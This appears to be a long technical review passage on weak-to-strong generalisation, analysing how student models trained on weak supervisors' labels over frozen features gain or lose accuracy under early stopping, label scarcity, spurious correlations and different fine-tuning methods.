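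If the target has a single degree, stopping training at a suitable time gives the student an error of order L², where L is the supervisor's error. For example, with a degree-2 target and a supervisor with d³ units, the supervisor's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². The result rests on a Gaussian assumption similar to that of Medvedev and colleagues, but simulations with 8 to 28 input dimensions matched the formulas closely.

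Oliveira and Paquette split the student's error into two parts to explain when training should stop. The error from parts of the target the student hasn't learned yet falls during training, while the error it copies from the supervisor rises. The best time to stop is after the student has learned the target and before it reaches the highest degrees the supervisor could represent, where most of the supervisor's errors lie.

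A target that mixes degrees may have no ideal stopping time. In one of the paper's examples, the target is mostly of degree 2, with a small degree-4 part, and the supervisor has d⁵ units, enough to learn both. The supervisor's error L is of order d⁻³, so a quadratic improvement would give d⁻⁶, but the best any student achieves is d⁻⁵, or L^(5/3). By the time the student has learned the small degree-4 part, it has also copied many of the degree-4 errors that the supervisor made while fitting the main part.

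Early stopping helps much less when the supervisor can't represent part of the target. In another example, the supervisor has d³ units and the degree-4 part makes up a share of the target proportional to 1/d. The supervisor misses nearly all of that part, so the weak labels contain almost none of it. The supervisor's error and its best student's error are both of order 1/d, so the student improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor.

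### Too few labels to complete the copy

A student trained to convergence without a penalty copies only part of its supervisor when it has fewer weak labels than features. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate when this partial copying helps, assuming both models have the same d features. With N weak labels, the student keeps, on average, a larger share of the supervisor's weights in directions where the features vary more. The shares over all d directions add up to N, so with 1,000 features and 300 weak labels the average share is 30%.

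If every feature varies equally, every direction has the same share, N/d, and the student's expected error is

(N/d) × supervisor error + (1 − N/d) × error of always predicting zero

When all the variances are equal, the student can beat only a supervisor that is worse than useless. Unequal variances are therefore essential, and Zeinalpour and Najafi study the case where the i-th largest variance is i^(−α). Their supervisor has fewer labels than features, and its labels are noisy.

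When N is a fixed fraction of a large d, the student outperforms its supervisor at every fraction below 1 if α is between 1 and 2, but only above a critical fraction if α is between 2 and about 2.4. The results differ when N is small and fixed. At low noise, if α is between 1 and 2, a student trained on a single weak label is worse than its supervisor and outperforms it only above some larger number of labels. If α is between 2 and 2.5, no fixed number of labels is enough. At higher noise levels, the student can outperform its supervisor in two separate ranges of N, one at a handful of labels and one at a sizeable fraction of d.

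Zeinalpour and Najafi ask whether the number of labels still matters when the student is also wider than the supervisor. They use the linear random-feature model of Medvedev and colleagues, but train the student to convergence. The smallest of three quantities determines the outcome: the number of weak labels, the number of random features in the student, and the number of inputs.

| Smallest number | When the student gains | Effect of more weak labels |
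|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | Within a limited range of label counts | Eventually removes the gain |
| Student's random features | Above a minimum width | Reduces estimation noise |
| Inputs | Never, because it copies exactly | None |

Zeinalpour and Najafi call the scarcest quantity the active bottleneck. Experiments that add weak labels can help identify it. If the student's accuracy rises and then falls back, a shortage of labels was probably keeping the student from learning the supervisor's errors. If accuracy keeps rising, something other than a label shortage must be keeping the student from learning those errors.

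A shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the gains that Burns and colleagues found with DINO probes. Their ViT-B/8 student had 40,000 weak labels and 768 features, or about 52 labels per feature. The regression theory doesn't carry over exactly to AlexNet's hard labels, but this student had far more labels than features.

### Classifiers that fit every weak label

The number of labels can also determine whether classification succeeds. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies yes-or-no classifiers that fit every training label exactly with the smallest possible weights. The student's features include all of the supervisor's, so it can represent the supervisor perfectly. Even so, as the problem grows, the student's accuracy can approach 100% while the supervisor's approaches 50%.

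This is possible because a supervisor that is almost guessing may still put a little weight on the correct direction. Wu and Sahai write a classifier's score as λz + noise, where the sign of z gives the correct answer and both z and the noise have variance 1. The classifier's accuracy is then ½ + arctan(λ)/π, so λ = 0.1 gives 53% and λ = 10 gives 97%. The student's features have more of their variance in the correct direction than the supervisor's do, so with enough weak labels the student learns the weak signal and amplifies it.

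The threshold depends on how the numbers of features and labels grow with n, the number of correct labels the supervisor had. The student has n^p features, of which n^r are favoured with higher variance. The favoured features, which include the correct direction, together have a share n^(−q) of the total variance. The supervisor has its own values, q_w and r_w. With n^u weak labels, the student succeeds if

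u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and is reduced to guessing if u is below this value.

Wu and Sahai ran simulations with n = 50. In one, q_w + r_w was 1.4 and the student had about 2,500 features (p = 2, q = r = 0.6). The threshold is u = 1, so the theorem predicts that the student succeeds if the number of weak labels grows faster than n. In another, the student had about 350 features (p = 1.5, r = 0.8). The threshold rises to 1.7, above the range of u that the theorem covers, so the theorem predicts that the student guesses at random throughout that range. The simulations agreed with both predictions, although at this size accuracy changed gradually with the number of weak labels.

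The theorem also sets an upper limit on the number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect that a student trained by gradient descent would start to imitate its supervisor once it had many more weak labels than features, but they don't prove it. They do show that a student with the same feature variances as its supervisor can't go from guessing to success. The gain therefore depends on the student having both better features and enough labels.

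This is consistent with the proof by Medvedev and colleagues that a student can't improve much on a very poor supervisor, because the two results measure success differently. The proof limits gains in squared error but doesn't rule out large gains in accuracy. For example, a student that predicts 1% of the correct value for every input has a squared error of 0.98, barely better than always predicting zero, but it gets every sign right.

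### Noise in features that the student lacks

A student that lacks some of the supervisor's features can filter out noise even without regularisation, early stopping or limited data. With unlimited weak labels, it would remove all the noise that its own features can't express. Dong and colleagues calculate how much remains when the labels are limited.

In their model, the supervisor learns from n noisy correct labels and its features span d_w dimensions. The student learns from N weak labels, its features span d_s dimensions, and the two sets overlap in d_o dimensions. Neither model has a penalty. For Gaussian features, the part of the student's error that comes from noise in the supervisor's training labels is

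σ²/(n − d_w − 1) × [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)]

The student copies all the noise in the dimensions it shares with the supervisor, however many weak labels it has. Noise in the dimensions that only the supervisor has is unrelated to anything the student can represent, so it averages out like random label errors and shrinks to d_s/N of its original size, where d_s is the number of student dimensions and N is the number of weak labels. With 100 student dimensions and 1,000 weak labels, a tenth of this noise remains.

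Dong and colleagues give the supervisor's own variance as σ²d_w/n. This is the standard value for the inputs it trained on. For new Gaussian inputs, the standard value is σ²d_w/(n − d_w − 1), which has the same denominator as the student's. With this value, the share of the supervisor's variance that the student inherits is

d_o/d_w + (1 − d_o/d_w) × d_s/N

The table gives this share for a student with 100 dimensions and a supervisor with 200, the sizes Dong and colleagues used in their synthetic experiments.

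| Shared dimensions | 1,000 weak labels | Unlimited weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 5% |
| 50 | 32.5% | 25% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45% |

In a nested family, the student has all of the supervisor's dimensions, so the share is 100% and this mechanism gives no gain.

In the synthetic experiments, students beat their supervisors at overlaps of both 10 and 90 when label noise was the main source of error. With an overlap of 10, they also beat the same strong model trained directly on the supervisor's correct labels, provided n was moderate and N was large. With an overlap of 90, they didn't, so training directly on the correct labels would have been better. When Dong and colleagues lowered the label noise to about the same level as the error from imperfect features, some students failed to beat even their supervisors.

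### Separating the mechanisms in a testbed

A frozen-representation testbed can control most of these mechanisms individually.

| Mechanism | To switch it on | To switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Features the student lacks | Remove some of the supervisor's features from the student | Use a nested family |
| Student's penalty | Raise it from near zero | Keep it near zero |
| Early stopping | Stop the student at a series of times | Train to convergence |
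| Shortage of weak labels | Use fewer labels than features | Use many more labels than features |
| Limited student width | Give the student fewer than d random mixtures | Give it all d features |

Penalties and early stopping shrink weights in similar ways, so an experimenter should switch both off to show that neither is responsible for a gain. With hard labels, the student may still need a very small penalty, as well as enough varied examples to determine the supervisor's decision boundary.

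Whether regularisation or early stopping helps a student also depends on the supervisor. With plenty of correct labels, a regression supervisor built on the leading principal components learns the right weights for those components and lacks the others. Reducing its weights can only increase the error, so neither a penalty nor early stopping should help its student. A supervisor built on random mixtures has unwanted weight on many components, and reducing those weights can help a great deal. An experimenter could train both kinds of supervisor on the same frozen network, match their accuracy, and check whether early stopping helps only the students of the random-mixture supervisor.

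Some published gains may be due in large part to regularisation settings. When Dong and colleagues predicted ages from photographs, they gave every model the same tiny penalty of 10⁻⁶. They found that PGR rose when they added noise to the training labels, and took this as evidence that students gain by reducing variance. But noisier labels need a larger penalty, so adding noise also left the supervisors' fixed penalty further from its best value. A tuned supervisor would have left less noise for the student to remove. Zeinalpour and Najafi also derive their gains for a supervisor that fits noisy labels without a penalty, and their theorem doesn't show how much of the gains would remain after tuning.

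The random-feature gains of Medvedev and colleagues are safer in this respect because their supervisor already has the lowest squared error possible with its features, so no penalty could improve it. The gains depend instead on stopping the student's training at a good time.

Burns and colleagues found almost no gain for students of the truncated probes M_k, but they used only the default penalty and one number of weak labels. A stronger penalty or fewer labels might have produced a gain, even if the student had learned nothing from its additional features.

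Two controls would help to interpret such a result. The first is to tune the supervisor's penalty on held-out correct labels. The second is to train another student on the same weak labels, with the same search over penalties and stopping times, but using only the supervisor's features. Any gain this student makes comes from filtering alone, so only the full student's lead over it can come from the extra features.

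## What can frozen features show about generalisation to unfamiliar data?

A classifier may do well on data like its training set and badly on unfamiliar data. If training changed the whole network, it's hard to find out why, because the features and the weights on them changed together. With a frozen representation, the main possibilities are that the features lack the information the new data require, at least in a form a linear classifier can use, or that the last layer gives that information the wrong weight. An experimenter can tell these apart by training a new last layer on correct labels for balanced data, in which shortcuts that worked on the original training set no longer work.

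### Missing features and badly weighted ones

Suppose a probe has to tell waterbirds (y = 1) from landbirds (y = −1), which are equally common. One feature, c, describes the bird and equals y plus standard normal noise. Another, s, describes the background. It equals y in the 95% of photographs that show a bird in its usual habitat and −y in the rest. The background is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means.

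With plenty of data, logistic regression learns the score 2c + 2.94s, where 2.94 is log(0.95/0.05). If the experimenter retrains it on photographs in which bird and background are unrelated, the score becomes 2c. A probe that has only s does no better than chance after the same retraining.

| Features | Accuracy before retraining (usual habitat / unusual habitat) | Accuracy after retraining (both) |
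|---|---|---|
| c and s | 99% / 32% | 84% |
| s only | 100% / 0% | 50% |

Both probes fail on unusual backgrounds at first, and retraining shows that only the first had access to the information it needed. Retraining improves the first probe's accuracy on unusual backgrounds but lowers it from 96% to 84% on the original mix of photographs, where the background was a useful clue.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) developed this method, which they called deep feature reweighting, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with about 5% of the training birds on the wrong background for their type. They then froze all the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird type and background. Accuracy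 on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy on the original mix fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people were men, accuracy in the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

Their most revealing test used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The bottom object determined the label, but in one version the digit also matched the label in every training image. Networks trained on this version relied entirely on the digit and got 0% accuracy on the group of images where they did worst. When the harder object was another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer trained on the frozen features still reached high accuracy, so the network had learned features for the object without using them. Retraining the last layer worked much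 less well when the object was a car or truck, so the same 0% accuracy had different causes depending on the object.

A classifier can score well after last-layer retraining and still rely on the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied retraining to medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) explains that retraining the last layer changes how much each feature contributes to the output, but the spurious information stays in the features and is no harder to decode. A poor result is also inconclusive, because the balanced set may be too small for the number of features.

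In a weak-to-strong experiment, the labels are another possible cause of failure. An experimenter can distinguish this cause from the others by training three last layers on the same frozen features and testing all three on unfamiliar data. The first learns from weak labels on familiar data, the second from correct labels on familiar data, and the third from correct labels on unfamiliar data. If even the third does badly, the features are probably inadequate. If only the first two do badly, the familiar examples did not determine the right weights. If only the first does badly, the weak labels caused the failure.

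### When supervisor and student see different mixes of data

The share of unusual cases may differ between the data a supervisor learns from and the data it then labels. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei study this with a regression model and with frozen image networks. They call the unusual cases the minority group. Its share is η_ℓ in the supervisor's labelled data, η_u in the student's unlabelled data and η_t in the test data.

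In the regression model, the true value is a weighted sum of d core features, such as those that describe a bird. Group features, such as those that describe the background, have different averages in the two groups. The supervisor's representation contains the core features and the product of each one with each of p − 1 group features, for pd features in total. The student's representation has the same form, with no more group features than the supervisor's. Both representations can express the weighted sum exactly, so the supervisor's errors come only from noise of variance σ² in its n labels.

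The formulas are simplest when the student has plenty of weak labels and shares none of the supervisor's group features. In units of σ²d/n, the errors are then

supervisor error = p + M(η_t − η_ℓ)²

student error = 1 + M(η_u − η_ℓ)²

M is the squared distance between the two groups' averages, measured on the supervisor's group features and divided by the variance within a group. The student can't reproduce how the supervisor's errors vary with the background, so it learns roughly what the supervisor would predict for the average background in the student's data. A regression is most accurate near the average of its training data, so the student inherits more error as η_u moves away from η_ℓ.

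The student always improves on its supervisor if η_u equals η_ℓ, but may not if they differ. For example, if η_ℓ is 0.4, η_u is 0.1 and the test data are balanced, the student does worse than its supervisor whenever M is larger than 12.5(p − 1). With p = 2 and M = 20, the supervisor's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. The student's error would have been 1 if the shares had matched. Even with matching shares, the gain is smaller if student and supervisor have group features in common, as in the model of Dong and colleagues.

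These formulas fit a gradual shift in the average background better than they fit two separate groups. With η_ℓ = 0.5, the first formula adds M/4 to the supervisor's error on each group alone but nothing on an even mixture of the two, although the error on a mixture has to be the average of the errors on its parts. This happens because the derivation uses η² where a mixture of two groups would give η, which leaves out the variation between the groups. With this variation included, and if the student's features carry no information about the group, the errors in the example become about 2.1 for the supervisor and 1.3 for the student. The mismatch still raises the student's error, but the student now does better than its supervisor. The case for outright failure between distinct groups therefore has to rest on experiments.

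In these experiments, Liu and colleagues used five pretrained image networks, including ResNet-18, CLIP and DINOv2, which gave ten supervisor-student pairs. They froze every network and trained only classification layers. The four datasets were Waterbirds, faces in which age and gender were correlated (BFFHQ), cats and dogs in indoor or outdoor scenes (BG-COCO), and nine kinds of object, usually against matching backgrounds (ImageNet-9). The test sets were balanced. The supervisor learned from balanced data in one series of runs and from data with the dataset's original bias in the other. In both series, they increased the share of minority examples in the student's data and recorded how the student's gain over its supervisor changed.

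| Dataset | Minority share in the biased data | Balanced supervisor: pairs whose gain rose | Biased supervisor: pairs whose gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In both series, students usually did best when their data had roughly the same bias as their supervisor's. Surprisingly, more balanced data made the students of biased supervisors less accurate. Their smaller gains must reflect lower student accuracy, because the supervisor and the test set stayed the same. One likely reason is that a biased supervisor tends to mislabel minority examples. If it is wrong on 1% of majority examples and 40% of minority ones, raising the minority share from 5% to 50% raises the share of wrong labels from 3% to about 20%, and the extra wrong labels all match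 what the shortcut would predict. The pattern is consistent across datasets, but the ten pairs reuse the same five networks, so they are not ten independent tests.

### Retraining on the student's most confident examples

Balanced, correctly labelled data would allow the experimenter to retrain the last layer directly. Liu and colleagues propose a method for when there are none. After the student has learned from the weak labels, they keep only the examples on which its predictions are most confident and train it again on the weak labels for those. They also replace the usual cross-entropy loss with

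loss = (1 − r^q)/q

where r is the probability the student gives to the weak label and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy, which grows without limit as r falls. With q = 0.7, the loss on one example can't exceed about 1.4, so a single wrong label has less influence.

The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of mismatch. The average relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group improved by 21% on average, and the method gave larger improvements than the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues.

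When a biased supervisor labels balanced data, the student's most confident examples come almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of them have correct labels. Retraining on them therefore brings the student's data closer to the supervisor's. In this setting on Waterbirds, the choice of examples mattered much more than the choice of loss. Using all the examples instead of the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by only 1.0. Selecting confident examples would be much less useful if the student were confident about the supervisor's mistakes, as a student that copies its supervisor well might be. The experiments took any validation images they needed from the balanced test pool, which a developer who didn't know about the bias wouldn't have.

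### Supervisors that label unfamiliar inputs

The supervisor may also have to label inputs unlike any it has seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had them label versions with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. They trained students on these labelled images and tested them on images with the same kind of corruption. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

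Jeon and colleagues report these failures as negative PGRs. When a student scores below its supervisor, PGR is negative only if the ceiling is above the supervisor's score. The same strong model therefore outperformed the supervisor when it had correct labels for the corrupted images, which suggests that useful features were available and that the weak labels caused the failures.

Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors, which in the basic version differ only in their random starting weights. These supervisors varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so it matters which one the student follows. The student's network stays frozen, and training alternates between updating its linear classifier and updating the weight given to each supervisor's labels. At first, the student learns only from examples on which all the supervisors agree, because otherwise it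 might favour whichever supervisor was closest to its own untrained guesses.

Jeon and colleagues tested RAVEN on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals, satellite images from new time periods, and text. They report improvements over the best alternative of 55% on image classification and 57% on text classification. Even without correct labels, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. This can work only if the supervisors make different mistakes, because comparing them can't reveal errors they all share.

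### Correct labels for easy examples only

People can often label easy cases reliably but can barely label hard ones. One can therefore train a model only on correctly labelled easy examples and test whether it learns to handle hard ones. Because none of the training labels are wrong, the experiment isolates the effect of the change in difficulty.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned language models on easy chess puzzles, those rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300. The ratings are based on how often people solve each puzzle. The models improved on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse. Because fine-tuning changed the whole network, the result doesn't show whether the models lacked features for difficult positions or had those features but learned to weight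 them badly.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, included frozen networks in a similar study of question answering. They measured the supervision gap recovered,

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on none. The baseline is the untrained strong model, whereas PGR uses the weak supervisor. For a linear probe, the "hard" term also serves as the diagnostic described above, because it shows what the same features can do with suitable labels.

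Their main model was Llama 2 70B. With ten or fewer worked examples in the prompt, SGR was between 70% and 100% on four datasets. The estimate for school science questions (ARC) was 96% ± 10 when they defined difficulty by school year. The other estimates were much less certain. SGR was 97% ± 59 for college science and mathematics (MMLU) and 72% ± 93 for general-knowledge questions that need several steps (StrategyQA). Neither differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

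Hase and colleagues built their probes by joining the activations of the middle and last layers, which gave 16,384 features for each possible answer, and training a linear score on only 160 questions. The table compares these probes with other methods when the training and test questions covered all difficulty levels.

| Dataset | Untrained | Examples in the prompt | Linear probe | Low-rank fine-tuning |
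|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| MMLU | 48.3% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| StrategyQA | 62.4% | 70.0% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The probes did at least as well as low-rank fine-tuning on the same number of questions, so freezing the network did little harm to performance here. It is less clear whether probes generalise from easy to hard questions as well as low-rank fine-tuning does. Hase and colleagues found that SGR varied somewhat with the training method, and they named prompting and low-rank fine-tuning as the methods for which it stayed high.

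They also used probes to compare the value of easy and hard labels. If hard questions cost twice as much to label, a probe trained on easy ones usually did better on hard test questions for the same budget. On MMLU, easy labels were also better when 10% of them and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. However, there were signs that easy examples help less when they are much easier than the test. On college-level science and mathematics questions, SGR with prompting fell from 74% with US eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones.

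These results are for a 2023 model, and Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that its pretraining data contained the test questions. Experts could check the answers to all the hard questions, so the experiments can't show what happens on problems that nobody can label.

### Features that form only during training

An experiment on frozen features can't show what the network would have learned if its other layers had been free to change. Kirichenko and colleagues show how much this can matter for image classifiers, which often go by texture more than shape. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape in 21% of the cases where it recognised one of the two. They raised this to 34% by training a new last layer on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed. A network trained from scratch on the same images chose the shape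 81% of the time. The new last layer had well over a million training images, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the difference. The original network probably lacked shape features that the network trained from scratch had developed.

Features also change during a single training run. *Complexity Matters* (2024) tracks these changes by retraining the last layer at different stages, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. Retraining improved worst-group accuracy at every stage, especially early on. In some settings, the spurious feature became harder to decode as the network learned the core one. A representation stored at one stage would not show these changes. Full fine-tuning on weak labels could also create new features for the task or for the supervisor's mistakes, and a probe on the original activations could not use either.

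## Does full fine-tuning behave like training only the last layer?

Burns and colleagues ran their weak-to-strong experiment with both full fine-tuning and linear probes on some of their language tasks. For the probes, they froze both the supervisor's and the student's networks and trained a new linear classifier on each, for up to 200 passes through the data and with no penalty on large weights. Fine-tuning produced more accurate models, but the trends were qualitatively similar.

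The comparison plots accuracy against student size. Each version had its own supervisors and ceilings, so a probe student and a fine-tuned student could each recover half of their gap and still differ greatly in accuracy. Similar trends therefore don't mean that a probe can replace a fine-tuned model.

### What weak labels do to the representation

Burns and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training. They fine-tuned a strong model on weak labels, froze it, and then trained a probe on its final activations with correct labels. The table gives average accuracies over a subset of the language tasks.

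| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original network, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

The gap between 72% and 82% shows that for most of these tasks the original final activations did not hold the answer in a fully linear form. Fine-tuning on weak labels closed six of those ten points. Both probes were trained on correct labels, so the fine-tuning must have improved the features, making the true answer easier to read from them.

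The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than a student fine-tuned on weak labels in the ordinary way. So after fine-tuning, the student's representation contained more information about the correct answers than its last layer used.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let u and v be independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and let the correct answer be "yes" when they match. The product uv gives the answer, but no linear classifier on u and v gets more than three of the four combinations right. Suppose the supervisor labels short questions correctly and labels every long one "yes". If 40% of the questions are long, 80% of its labels are correct.

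A network that can change its features could fit these labels by computing uv and a second feature ℓ, which is 1 for long questions and 0 for short ones. The score uv + 2ℓ reproduces every label, so this student copies all the mistakes and has a PGR of zero. A new last layer trained on correct labels would give ℓ zero weight and answer every question correctly. But the network could also fit the labels with a single feature that mixes uv and length, and then a new last layer would not help.

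The effect resembles what Kirichenko and colleagues found with image classifiers that had learned a shortcut. In both cases the features supported more accurate predictions than the last layer made. The 78% figure is a diagnostic, because reaching it requires correct labels. For a method that doesn't require them, Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels and then applying a probe technique that also needs only weak labels. Anyone who tries this should also check whether the supervisor's mistakes have become easier to predict from the features, as they did in the example.

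The 72% figure may understate what the original network contained. A language model uses its final activations to predict the next word, and an earlier layer may represent the answer more linearly. Prompting results support this. On seven of the tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning. They could already work out many of the answers without any change to their weights, but a linear classifier on the last layer could not extract them all.

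Representations can also improve without labels. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without using the human preference labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. A testbed could do the same by training the network to predict unlabelled text from the task before freezing it.

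### The confidence loss

One of the methods that Burns and colleagues first found to work on probes was the confidence loss, which they then used in the main experiments. For a single yes-or-no question it is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, g) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability of "yes", g is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's own answer, which is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. CE(f, g) is the cross-entropy −g log f − (1 − g) log(1 − f). The first term encourages agreement with the supervisor, and the second encourages confidence in the student's own answer. Their sum is the cross-entropy with the target (1 − α)g + αf̂.

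Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the student gives it 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.8. With α = 0.5 the target is 0.4, so the student's probability of "yes" rises slightly but its answer is still "no". With α = 0.75 the target is 0.2, so training lowers that probability and moves the student further from the supervisor.

This would be harmful at the start, when the student's answers are still arbitrary, so Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which matched their balanced datasets and kept the student from becoming confident in the same answer for every example. This balancing usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few settings,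 and it is practical only for tasks with few classes.

Under full fine-tuning, the loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student trained with the smallest supervisor. It made smaller students slightly worse. The gain came mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and it largely disappeared when the prompt contained the weak label.

Ordinary probe training on a frozen representation has the advantage of being convex. The extra term rewards confidence in either answer and is not convex, so the result can depend on the starting weights and on how quickly α rises.

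Burns and colleagues also tried simpler losses that push the student's probability away from 0.5, such as a penalty on the entropy of its predictions. These helped in early probe experiments but generally did worse than the confidence loss under fine-tuning. When the student's probability is just above the 0.5 threshold, the confidence term pushes it up with nearly its maximum strength, while the entropy penalty hardly moves it. Burns and colleagues did not test whether this difference explains the results.

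### Bootstrapping and regularisation

Bootstrapping also worked on probes first. The experimenter trains a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before, instead of having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. Burns and colleagues applied this to chess puzzles, where PGR had been low when supervisor and student were far apart in size. They used two intermediate models and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off for large students under direct supervision.

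Preliminary experiments showed only small improvements on the language datasets and none on reward modelling. In those settings, a larger difference in model size had not lowered PGR, so there was less reason to split the difference into steps.

Probes and fine-tuning differ more clearly in how they respond to regularisation. When a linear student can copy its supervisor, its entire gain can come from a well-chosen penalty. Under fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from a stronger weight penalty or from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Restricting the update to low-rank adapters didn't help either, nor did training a probe first and then fine-tuning every layer. The researchers did not fully tune each method, and they note that their students were already poor at imitating the supervisor, so regularisation could matter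 more for students that imitate well.

These comparisons are better at showing whether successes on probes carry over to full fine-tuning than whether failures do. Researchers who screen ideas on probes will tend to fine-tune with the ones that worked, so they may never discover that a rejected idea would have helped a fine-tuned model. A fair test would run a fixed list of methods with both probes and full fine-tuning, then compare the rankings.

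### Probes on an openly available model

EleutherAI got much less encouraging results from probes when it used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 21 language datasets. The students that outperformed their supervisors were trained with low-rank adapters rather than full fine-tuning.

The team then trained probes on the activations of Llama's 16th layer out of 32, using Qwen's predictions as labels. One was a logistic regression and another classified each example by its 50 nearest neighbours among the stored vectors. The team used the probes in three ways:

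- as students in their own right
- to find the 10% of training examples on which probe and supervisor disagreed most, and remove them before training the language model
- to relabel the training set, so that the language model learned from the probe instead of the supervisor

All three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. Probes beat the fine-tuned student on a few datasets but failed badly on many others, sometimes with extremely low PGRs. Changing the layer, the penalty or the number of neighbours did not obviously help, although middle layers seemed slightly better than early or late ones.

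These results are compatible with the similar trends that Burns and colleagues found. Burns and colleagues' probe students learned from other probes, whereas the probes in the EleutherAI study learned from a fine-tuned supervisor, which may be more accurate than the best linear classifier on the strong network's features. If the probe's ceiling is 72%, for example, and the supervisor is 75% accurate, the probe will usually do worse than its supervisor however well it generalises. Training the same probes on correct labels would show whether this happened.

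EleutherAI also tested the confidence loss on its language-model student. The loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135, or 0.079 in a rank-based test). If the loss had no effect, it would do better on 16 or more datasets only about 1% of the time, so the weaker results of the other tests suggest that the margins tended to be larger on the datasets where it did worse. The models may have been too small for the loss to help, since EleutherAI estimates that its pair of models corresponds to a size range in which the loss also made little difference in OpenAI's experiments.

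In another experiment, the team used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. They did this twice, and performance did not consistently improve.

### Do larger students find it harder to copy?

In a nested family of probes, a larger student can copy any smaller model, but Burns and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned language models agreed less with their supervisors, especially where the supervisors were wrong. They found this on language tasks, chess and reward modelling, even without early stopping.

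On a yes-or-no task, a student that rejects a wrong label gives the right answer. This trend therefore doesn't show that larger students were worse at imitation, since part of it may only reflect their greater accuracy.

Comparing each student with its ceiling can help to separate the two. Even the ceiling, which is trained on correct labels, will share some of the supervisor's mistakes, because some questions are hard for both. Suppose a small ceiling model repeats 50% of the supervisor's mistakes and a large one repeats 30%. If the small student repeats 70% and the large student 50%, weak supervision has added 20 percentage points in both cases, so the large student has imitated the supervisor as much as the small one has.

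The chess results are better evidence that imitation itself declined. A chess position allows many wrong moves, so student and supervisor can both be wrong without agreeing. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy stayed roughly flat as the students grew. Agreement on chess still fell with student size, so greater accuracy can't easily account for the whole decline.

A student model may also fail to learn to copy its teacher even when it has the capacity to. Burns and colleagues cite earlier studies of knowledge distillation, in which one model trains on another's predictions, where it was surprisingly hard to get students with ample capacity to match their teachers. With probes, convex training closes this gap once there are enough labels. Fine-tuning a deep network isn't guaranteed to do so, and a nested family should therefore exaggerate how well current language models copy one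 another. The nested family may be closer to the future models that Burns and colleagues expect to be good at imitating people.

### Fine-tuning as a very large linear model

Some fine-tuning is mathematically close to training a probe. Let θ be the list of all the network's weights before fine-tuning and Δ the change that training makes to them. If Δ is small enough, the output for an input x is approximately

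f(x; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · Δ

The gradient ∇f(x; θ) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. It doesn't depend on Δ, so it works like a frozen representation with one feature per network weight, and Δ corresponds to the probe's weights. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime.

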